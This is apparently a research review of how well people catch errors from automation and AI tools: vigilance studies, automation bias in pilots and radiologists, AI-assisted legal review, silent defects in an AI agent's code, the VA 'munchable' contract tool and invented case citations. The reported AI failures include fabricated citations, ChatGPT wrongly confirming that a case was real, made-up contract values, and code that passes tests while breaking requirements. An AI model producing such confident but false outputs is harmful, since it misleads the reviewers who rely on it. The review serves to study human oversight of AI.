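During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they were well trained and motivated, yet missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half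 hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they monitor. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) describes experiments from the 1960s in which people became less willing to report a doubtful signal, and others in which they became worse at telling signals from non-signals. It also suggests a simpler explanation, that people stop looking for a while, which would be hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two. A lawyer reviewing documents who has become reluctant to raise doubts might still record them if doing so were easy, but this would not help a lawyer who has stopped looking.

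Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The decline in detection may matter less for contract review than for radar monitoring. A lawyer sets her own pace and moves between documents, whereas Mackworth's participants stared at a single dial. Experiments with complex displays are a closer comparison, but their results conflict. People who watched three displays at once got worse almost immediately. Other people, who monitored 6 to 36 sources of signals, showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout.

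### Bainbridge's argument against leaving people to monitor

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied the vigilance research to chemical plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the remaining tasks, plus the job of making sure the automation works. Since nobody can watch effectively for rare problems for more than about half an hour, the plant needs an automatic alarm. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator won't monitor it effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as a lawyer can mark an answer as complete without taking in its content.

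Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. The operator's skills fade from lack of use. When the automation fails, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than before. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

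Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too strict. In three sets of results reproduced in *The vigilance decrement*, people still detected more than half of the signals after 80 to 120 minutes. Her argument about superior computers is also weaker for documents, because a lawyer can usually tell whether one answer about one clause is right, and the tool's main advantage is reading several hundred contracts quickly. Her point about skill applies more directly, because a reviewer who only confirms answers gets little practice at finding exceptions herself. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and a system that makes silent errors does not.

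### Reliable automation and competing tasks

People in aviation blamed "complacency" for accidents well before anyone measured it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, trace the concern about pilots relying too much on automation to a 1981 paper. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*.

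Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on target by hand and manage its fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

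After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Overall, the constant group caught about a third of the failures, and the other group caught about four fifths. Tiredness can't explain the gap, since both groups worked for the same length of time. The rarity of failures can't fully explain it either, because the constant group included people whose automation failed often. How predictably the automation behaved seems to matter, as well as how often it was right.

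When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability, probably because looking at the gauges took no time from other tasks. With three tasks, every look at the gauges took time from steering and fuel, which would visibly go wrong if neglected, while the automated task usually looked fine. An earlier air-traffic simulation by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) showed no clear sign of complacency, but its participants also had just one task.

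A lawyer who only checks the tool's answers may still be at risk of complacency, because she has to choose between reading more of one contract and starting the next. A deadline could compete for her attention as steering did in the simulation.

A very reliable system may fail only once while someone is watching. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) simulated this with a single failure in a half-hour session. In the more complex versions of the task, fewer people detected the failure when it occurred near the end of the session than near the beginning. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air-traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the aid missed a conflict late in the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the aid.

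When people notice a system's first failure, their trust in it tends to drop sharply and recover slowly, which gives them some protection against the next failure. A lawyer who reviews the supplier contract and never learns about the exception on page 3 gets no such protection, and will trust the tool slightly more afterward.

Automation can also get worse gradually, for example when an office starts receiving a new kind of document. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that became less reliable without warning. It measures how far reliability had to fall before people had a 50% chance of reporting a failure. From the middle of the task onward, this drop was larger for an aid that had started out 90% reliable than for the comparison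 aid. People became more sensitive to the decline as they saw more cases, so a good early record seems to delay detection but not prevent it.

Automation can still improve people's overall performance. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey ran a flight simulation in which alarms supported one of three tasks and were between 69% and 94% reliable. Every group with alarms did better on that task than a group without them, and the most reliable alarms helped most. These results measure performance on the whole task, though, and the alarms handled most of its events correctly. A slide presentation hosted by NASA describes a general pattern in which more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails.

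### Missed events and wrong instructions

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid doesn't announce and, separately, how often they follow its wrong instructions. In a 1999 experiment they ran with Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task. Some had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and all of them could see gauges that were always correct.

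Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events, so the events were easy to see for anyone who looked. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found both mistakes among professional pilots. In one simulated flight, a false message reported an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only have reduced the engine to idle. Asking lawyers how carefully they check a tool may therefore reveal little about what they do.

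Two students working as a crew were as likely as one student alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. If two people each missed 41% of the events independently, both would miss only 17%, so the crews' failures can't have been independent. Both students were watching the same aid, and each may have assumed that the other was checking. A company that adds a second reviewer who sees the same highlighted clause 14 should expect a much smaller drop in missed errors than two independent reviewers would give.

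Holding people accountable had mixed results. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but students who had to justify other parts of the task, such as their response times, did not. Telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who felt more responsible for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots also feel responsible.

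### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even if no machine is involved. In a 1969 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk. When such rows were more common, people detected a larger share of them and raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a larger disk.

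Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made the effect widely known with a task that resembled airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool among other objects.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Signal detection theory predicts part of this, since a sensible observer should require more evidence when targets are rare. People also gave up searching a picture sooner.

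The size of the effect depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people in such experiments often press "no" out of habit and realise the mistake a moment later. When participants could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic baggage images, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

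Results from radiology initially seemed to conflict too. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of chest images with an abnormality between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect. But they measured how well readers ranked abnormal images above normal ones, which doesn't change if readers merely demand more evidence before reporting something. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured misses directly by adding known cancer cases to the ordinary workload of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% in a laboratory session where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists in the clinic believed they were making real decisions about patients, so boredom and low stakes alone don't explain the effect.

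If reviewers missed an AI tool's errors at the rates in the table, cutting the tool's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the errors that get past review from 1.6% of answers to 0.3%. The prevalence effect would therefore probably not cause more errors to get past review when a tool improves, unless the improvement is small or other effects add to it.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had practised with rare signals later did worse than people who had practised with frequent ones, no matter how common the signals were by then. A reviewer who starts with a long run of ordinary contracts could similarly be slow to adjust when a batch of unusual ones arrives.

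### Mammograms with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether professionals defer to an automated system. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

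| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience more than doubled accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. An employer who compared senior and junior reviewers only on cases the tool got right could easily conclude that the junior reviewers were just as good.

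The gap of 37 to 60 points probably overstates the harm done by the advice. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. But wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be from a good tool, which could have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual. If so, radiologists might defer to AI more in practice.

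A later experiment did compare readers' performance with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how a team led by the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

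The tool's false marks did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly marked normal mammograms with the tool and 21% without it. This may be because a reader can inspect and dismiss a false mark but has nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. The same applies to wrong and missing findings in document tools. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment received a finished rating, which is harder to check piece by piece. The Nottingham experiment was small, with ten readers and 60 cases, 28 of which the tool got wrong.

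### The attentional account

Parasuraman and Manzey tried to explain these results together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their account, people have limited attention and give less of it to whatever automation seems to be handling. If nothing appears to go wrong, people take this as evidence that less attention was enough, and the habit grows. Noticing a failure reverses this for a while. When people pay less attention, those with other tasks may never look at the information that would reveal an error, while those given a suggested answer may look at that information but give it little weight.

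The eye-tracking results from Nottingham support the idea that people can look without noticing. When the tool missed a cancer, readers fixated on the images 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the tool, and fixations were 0.02 seconds shorter. These changes were small, but the detection rate fell by almost half. Checking that a lawyer opened page 3 would therefore not show that she had considered the information about liability on it.

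However, the account can fit most outcomes, because researchers can treat poor detection as evidence that attention had shifted even when they haven't measured attention separately.

Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. The results on experts mostly support them, since very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Training can still reduce the bias, however. In the crew experiments, teaching students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, though no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. Holding students accountable reduced both kinds of error. A reminder to check carefully is probably the weakest remedy, especially against findings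 the system has left out.

### How far this applies to reading documents

Most of these experiments were brief and used visual tasks, and the participants usually faced no consequences for mistakes. A lawyer, by contrast, works with a tool for months and could face a negligence claim if she misses an expensive clause. Real stakes may make her more careful, but they evidently didn't protect the radiologists in the breast screening service. Months of mostly correct answers could also build more trust than the ten correct suggestions in the mammography experiment.

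The flight simulations differ from document review more in what people have to detect than in what is at stake. Participants in the simulations knew what a malfunction looked like and could see it by glancing at a gauge. Finding an error in a contract may take an hour of reading, and the reviewer may not recognise the error when she reaches it. If people skip a glance that takes a second, they are presumably at least as likely to skip an hour of reading.

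The laboratory percentages therefore can't be applied directly to contract review. People missed 30% of the tools in cluttered pictures, but that doesn't mean lawyers will miss 30% of an AI system's errors. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, because deference and the prevalence effect appeared in several tasks and among both professionals and students.

In vigilance research, when signals could appear in several places, people concentrated on the most likely places and did worse overall. This result applies to the supplier contract, where the likely place for liability terms is clause 14, and both the lawyer's experience and the tool's highlight direct her there.

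## Experiments on people checking AI work on documents and text

In several recent experiments, people used or checked AI work on documents or code. These tasks resemble contract review more than watching gauges does. Participants mostly worked faster and produced better results with AI. Most of the experiments measured only the finished work, so it is less clear how many of the AI's errors participants caught.

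### Debt cases in Los Angeles

When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so a member of the court's staff may be the only person who checks the company's papers. The court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year for manual review. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, which averages 55 pages, and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

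In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found 37 with errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment and four in which it had asked for too much money. Another four had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases and found the same three problems in 32%, 10% and 4% of them, respectively.

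These cases had already passed review, so the audits show how many errors were missed but not what share were caught. A random sample of 100 requests for judgment gives better evidence of that share. Six had a defect that should have prevented judgment, and the court rejected none of the 100 on the requirements that the researchers audited. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, since a court that caught 39% of such defects would still miss six in a row about one time in twenty. But the court's ordinary review evidently had a lot of room for improvement before anyone added AI.

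The researchers built a tool to help with this review. For each requirement, it retrieves a few pages of the case file, and a language model copies the relevant quotes and tables. As in LEXI, ordinary software checks the quotes against the file and highlights them on the original page. The model then marks the requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, citing the verified quotes.

In a trial of the tool, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, some with the tool and some without, spending at most ten minutes per case. Students with the tool judged about 93% of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. They saved the most time where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a specific fact.

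### What the students did with the tool's errors

The results published in May 2026 don't separate the answers that the tool got wrong from those it got right. (The July version adds an analysis of over-reliance.) However, the May results do include the accuracy of the tool alone, and the published recall figures show how many defects each group caught:

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool | Defects caught alone | Defects caught with tool |
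|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment was recent enough to sue | 78% | 86% | 88% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Evidence for the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Evidence for the debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Evidence of who has owned the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

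The other two requirements had only one defect between them.

These averages are compatible with very different catch rates. The tool got the date of the last payment wrong 14% of the time, and the students using it got it wrong 12% of the time. The students might have caught one in seven of the tool's errors and left all its correct answers alone, or they might have caught every error and replaced 14% of its correct answers with wrong ones. The students did worse than the tool alone at judging whether the request matched the complaint, so they must have overruled at least 3% of its correct answers at those judgments.

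The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. Students wrongly marked a requirement as not satisfied roughly 155 times without the tool and roughly 85 times with it. Over all seven requirements, students without the tool caught 81 of 105 defects and students with it caught 87. On one requirement, whether the request matched the complaint, students with the tool caught seven more defects than students without it. On the other six requirements combined, students caught 70 of 86 defects without the tool and 69 with it.

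The students still judged the cases better with the tool. Without it, they rejected 79% of the cases with a defect that should have prevented judgment and 19% of the cases without one. With it, they rejected 86% and 9%. If they had only become less suspicious, they would have caught fewer defects. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.7 to 2.4, although the number of seriously defective cases was small.

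On addresses and balances, the students with the tool caught slightly fewer defects. They may have accepted the tool's finding that a requirement was satisfied, but differences of one or two cases could easily be chance. The time limit also affects the comparison, because when a student ran out of time, the website recorded the remaining requirements as satisfied. The slower group may therefore have missed some defects because they never reached them.

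The trial provides little evidence about unusual problems. Every defect was on a checklist the students had in front of them, and the most common one occurred in 16% of the reviews. The students also used the tool for only part of a four-hour session. Worledge and colleagues say that using it for weeks or months could lead to over-reliance, and they plan a year-long study at the court.

### Quotes, citations and fluent writing

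The tool's quotes are meant to make checking easier, and earlier research gives some reason to expect that they do. In the studies that Worledge and colleagues review, people relied more on wrong advice when an AI system explained its reasoning, but less when the explanation gave them evidence they could verify.

However, people can treat the mere presence of a citation as evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists two studies of such shortcuts. Kabir and colleagues (2024) found that users took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions as a sign of accuracy, and Ding and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for citations. These findings are compatible with the research on verifiable evidence, because a citation helps readers who open it but may mislead those who only notice it.

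The Los Angeles trial can't show which effect was stronger, because the students who got the tool's recommendations always got its citations too. The software check catches invented quotes but not genuine ones that give an incomplete answer, like clause 14 of the supplier contract.

How a tool presents its output may also matter. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting may have helped because it keeps the reader in the original document. But an average score could hide mistakes about passages the tool failed to highlight.

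### Better legal work and undetected errors

Other trials with law students measured the quality of the work they produced with AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported that access to GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave students Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI searches legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview was an early model that reasons at length first. There were 127 students, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

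An earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* also describes hallucinations (invented facts and cases) in the students' work. Students who used o1-preview submitted some, so they didn't catch everything the model made up. Those who used Vincent AI submitted about as many as students who used no AI. The students may have removed many hallucinations from Vincent's output, which would be very encouraging, or Vincent may have rarely hallucinated, in which case the result isn't evidence of how well people check. Researchers would need to know how many hallucinations Vincent produced before the students edited its work to tell which explanation is right.

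A count of hallucinations also excludes omissions. If a student's memo left out an important exception because the tool had, graders might mark it down for quality, but the count wouldn't include the error.

A later trial tested whether relying on AI leaves people with a weaker grasp of the material, which would make them worse at judging its output. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, gave about 100 law students a series of four tasks:

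1. They wrote a memo summarising the law from a packet of sources. Half of them used AI.
2. They answered multiple-choice questions about the sources, without AI.
3. They applied the law to a client's situation in a second memo, also without AI.
4. They all used AI to revise the second memo.

The students who had used AI in the first task did better in the third, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. Their first memos had been 50% to 70% better than the other students', according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said that the advantage in the third task disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped the students understand the law, and that they had retained this understanding.

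The result is evidence against the idea that using AI always makes people less able to think about a document, but the conditions were unusually good. The students had instructions to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask the AI follow-up questions. One of the researchers wrote in comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) that the packet was 12 pages long and the students had 75 minutes. A lawyer who could spend that long on every 12 pages of the supplier contract would read page 3 carefully, but she doesn't have that much time when she has several hundred contracts to review.

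The fourth task is more worrying because students with stronger memos tended to make them worse with AI, while those with weaker memos improved theirs. Schwarcz suspects that the stronger students were tired, had only about 20 minutes and deferred too much to the AI, which can make wording less precise without the writer noticing. If so, they accepted changes they knew enough to reject.

Part of this pattern could be chance, however. A memo that gets an unusually high grade will probably get a somewhat lower one the next time, even if the revision changed nothing important, and one that gets an unusually low grade will probably get a somewhat higher one. No group revised without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the AI caused.

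### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on computer code, measured whether people found known errors placed in an AI agent's work, which these trials did not measure. Each of the 36 participants used the agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code violated a requirement but still passed the tests. The instructions warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

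Participants easily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high for unsuccessful tasks as for successful ones, so a manager couldn't have used the ratings to decide which work to check again.

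Most participants made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the supplied tests. The researchers traced where each unsuccessful check went wrong:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as by asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
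| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the problem, because the total should have been zero. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, much as a contract reviewer might never open page 3, rather than read it and miss the problem.

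Skill and time both seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Measurements of eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably identify good checking.

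The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to do additional checks, but the checks they did were better targeted. The improvement may be due to feedback, practice or both.

Visible failures may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the earlier finding that noticing a system's failure reduces trust in it for a while, although recovery here was much faster. However, the 11 cases came from only six participants, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

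A survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) also links checking to experience of AI failures. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. It is unclear whether encountering fabrications leads students to check more, since students who check more also find more fabrications.

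### Why a contract is harder to check than code

Reviewers can test code by running it, which they can't do with a contract. Anyone who suspects a problem with refunds can make up an input, work out the right answer and compare it with the program's output. Running the program takes seconds, and the output doesn't depend on the AI agent's assessment of its own work. The participants also had a complete list of requirements for one short function, so they knew what the code was supposed to do.

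The lawyer can test the supplier contract in a similar way by imagining that the supplier leaks customer data and asking how much the buyer could recover. But she can't run the contract, so she has to find every relevant provision herself or ask the tool, which may search the same passages as before and report the same cap. She also has no list of required exceptions to check against, and the highlighted quote from clause 14 is the closest thing she has to a passed test.

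Some differences favour the lawyer. She is an expert in reading contracts, while most participants described themselves as intermediate programmers or beginners. She also has more at stake. One participant, who felt the tasks were unimportant, said they would have checked more in serious work.

The 39% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many errors lawyers would catch. It also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Participants were probably more alert than they would be at work, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than a good contract tool would produce. But the more general finding, that people can check actively and confidently without looking in the right place, seems likely to apply to contracts at least as much as to code.

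### Rare clauses over weeks of use

No experiment seems to have tracked how often lawyers catch AI errors on rare clauses over weeks of use. The trials with law students lasted hours, and most measured the quality of finished work. Williams similarly concludes that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely people are to catch the failures.

Such an experiment would be expensive. If one contract in 500 contains an exception like the one on page 3, a lawyer who reviews ten contracts a day would meet one about every ten weeks. Thirty lawyers taking part for ten weeks each would meet about 30. Even if the tool missed every one and the lawyers caught half, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The experiment would take 1,500 days of lawyers' time, and Schwarcz says it is already hard to pay for 100 lawyers to spend three hours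 on an experiment. Researchers could get more data by planting extra exceptions in the contracts, but that would make the exceptions less rare.

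## Failures in deployed document tools and the review duties that followed

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how people handle rare errors. Records of tools in everyday use could in principle show this, because they cover real documents and real stakes. Two of the best-known records concern court filings that cite invented cases and a tool that marked American government contracts for cancellation. Human review was supposed to be the safeguard in both, but the records contain little evidence of how well it worked.

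### The tool that reviewed veterans' contracts

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) within 30 days. The department, which runs hospitals and benefits for veterans, had about 90,000 contracts. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in June 2025 that officials had turned to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, on March 17 and wrote the first version of his review tool the next day, with help from AI.

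The tool worked in two passes. An older OpenAI model extracted each contract's number, value and other details, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. In a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica notes that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model the department already had under contract. In the supplier contract, the same limit would probably include the exception on page 3 and cut off the cap in clause 14.

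The instructions told the model to spare "direct patient care" but explained little about what hospitals need in order to provide it. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes the resulting tiers, which protected bedside nurses but made services "multiple layers removed" from care candidates for cutting. The model therefore marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable". It also flagged more than 500 contracts because the instructions listed their tasks as work VA staff could easily do, although the department had a hiring freeze.

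One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model entered "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, but still marked the contract munchable on the grounds that it had no evidence of a link to essential medical procedures. A line or two of code could have sent every contract with no extracted details to a person.

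The model also output made-up values, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the contracts would have totalled $37 billion, more than half of the $67 billion that VA (2025) gave as the value of all its contracts. Anyone who sorted the column would see the problem, as with the 400 identical dates in the cheque experiment. Lavingia acknowledged such errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

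### Unusual contracts or poor design

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and most of the known failures have simple causes:

| Failure | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The model marked internet service as munchable | Criteria written by people who know how VA hospitals work |
| It flagged the ceiling-lift contract without finding any details | The full contract, or a rule that passes such cases to a person |
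| It flagged very few diversity programmes, although the instructions targeted them | The full contract, since the opening pages rarely mention them |
| It reported wrong contract values | Values from the government's public spending database |

None of these remedies requires a model that handles unfamiliar documents better. The same wrong value appeared about 1,100 times, which oddities in individual contracts are unlikely to explain. Some of the contracts may still have been unusual, and ProPublica found that the model sometimes picked the wrong amount from a page or read an outdated version of a contract. Overall, the case is weak evidence about out-of-distribution inputs and much better evidence that organisations deploy tools with basic design faults.

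Lavingia's corrections may have made wrong flags more common. ProPublica found that the only clarifications in the instructions that responded to past errors addressed contracts the model had failed to flag. Correcting only missed contracts tends to raise recall but lower precision, which leaves more wrong flags for people to reject.

### What is known about the human check

Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the department terminated none "without human review". He said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. In a statement that ProPublica published a few days later, the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by the experts responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials. He said the cancellations would not harm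 veterans' care.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. That is about 1% of the flags. Staff may have rejected nearly all the flags, or reporters may have confirmed only a few of the cancellations. Even the confirmed cancellations may not have resulted from the tool, because the department had announced 585 cancellations on March 5, nearly two weeks before Lavingia wrote the tool.

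Most information about working conditions comes from the weeks before the tool existed. Some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. On February 21, officials received 1,049 contract actions (contracts or individual orders under them) to review in less than 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog's account of a later report by the department's inspector general. Spending 15 minutes on each would have taken 24 people the full 11 hours, and deputy under secretaries also had to approve the results. Some offices didn't finish, and one official told the inspector general that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

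On February 25, the department's secretary announced nearly $2 billion of cancellations. The Spokesman-Review reports that within two hours, the acting undersecretary for health emailed colleagues to identify more than 100 that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention. Leaders had overridden earlier objections from staff, but this time they halted the terminations. The check worked when someone with the knowledge to spot dangerous cuts and the seniority to object saw the list.

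The main finding of the inspector general's September 2026 report was that, of 2,210 contract actions, the department had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). Officials had reinstated the other 1,775 or never terminated them for convenience. The review seems to have covered lists that the department sent to Congress, and about 1,300 entries on one of those lists were supply orders that had ended normally, so these figures don't show that staff rejected 80% of the tool's flags.

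Heckman (2026) reports in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that staff generally followed the rules for terminating contracts. This is mildly reassuring, but an official can follow the rules and still end a contract that the department should have kept.

People made large errors too. The department told Congress that one contract action was worth over $21 billion, but it was worth about $74 million. The inspector general traced the inflated values to a dashboard that miscalculated them and to officials who didn't know contracting terms. The department initially reported ending contracts worth $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. It had valued all its contracts at $67 billion. The two totals may measure value differently, but the discrepancy should have prompted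 someone to check them.

The reviewers' catch rate is the share of the tool's wrong flags that staff rejected. Neither the number of wrong flags nor the number of those rejected seems to be public. The department may have similar trouble with newer tools. FedScoop describes a later inspector general's study, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, that found limited ability to monitor errors in the AI chat tools clinical staff use.

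### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited six court opinions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar confusion in other early cases, where lawyers thought the chatbot was equivalent to a legal database such as Westlaw.

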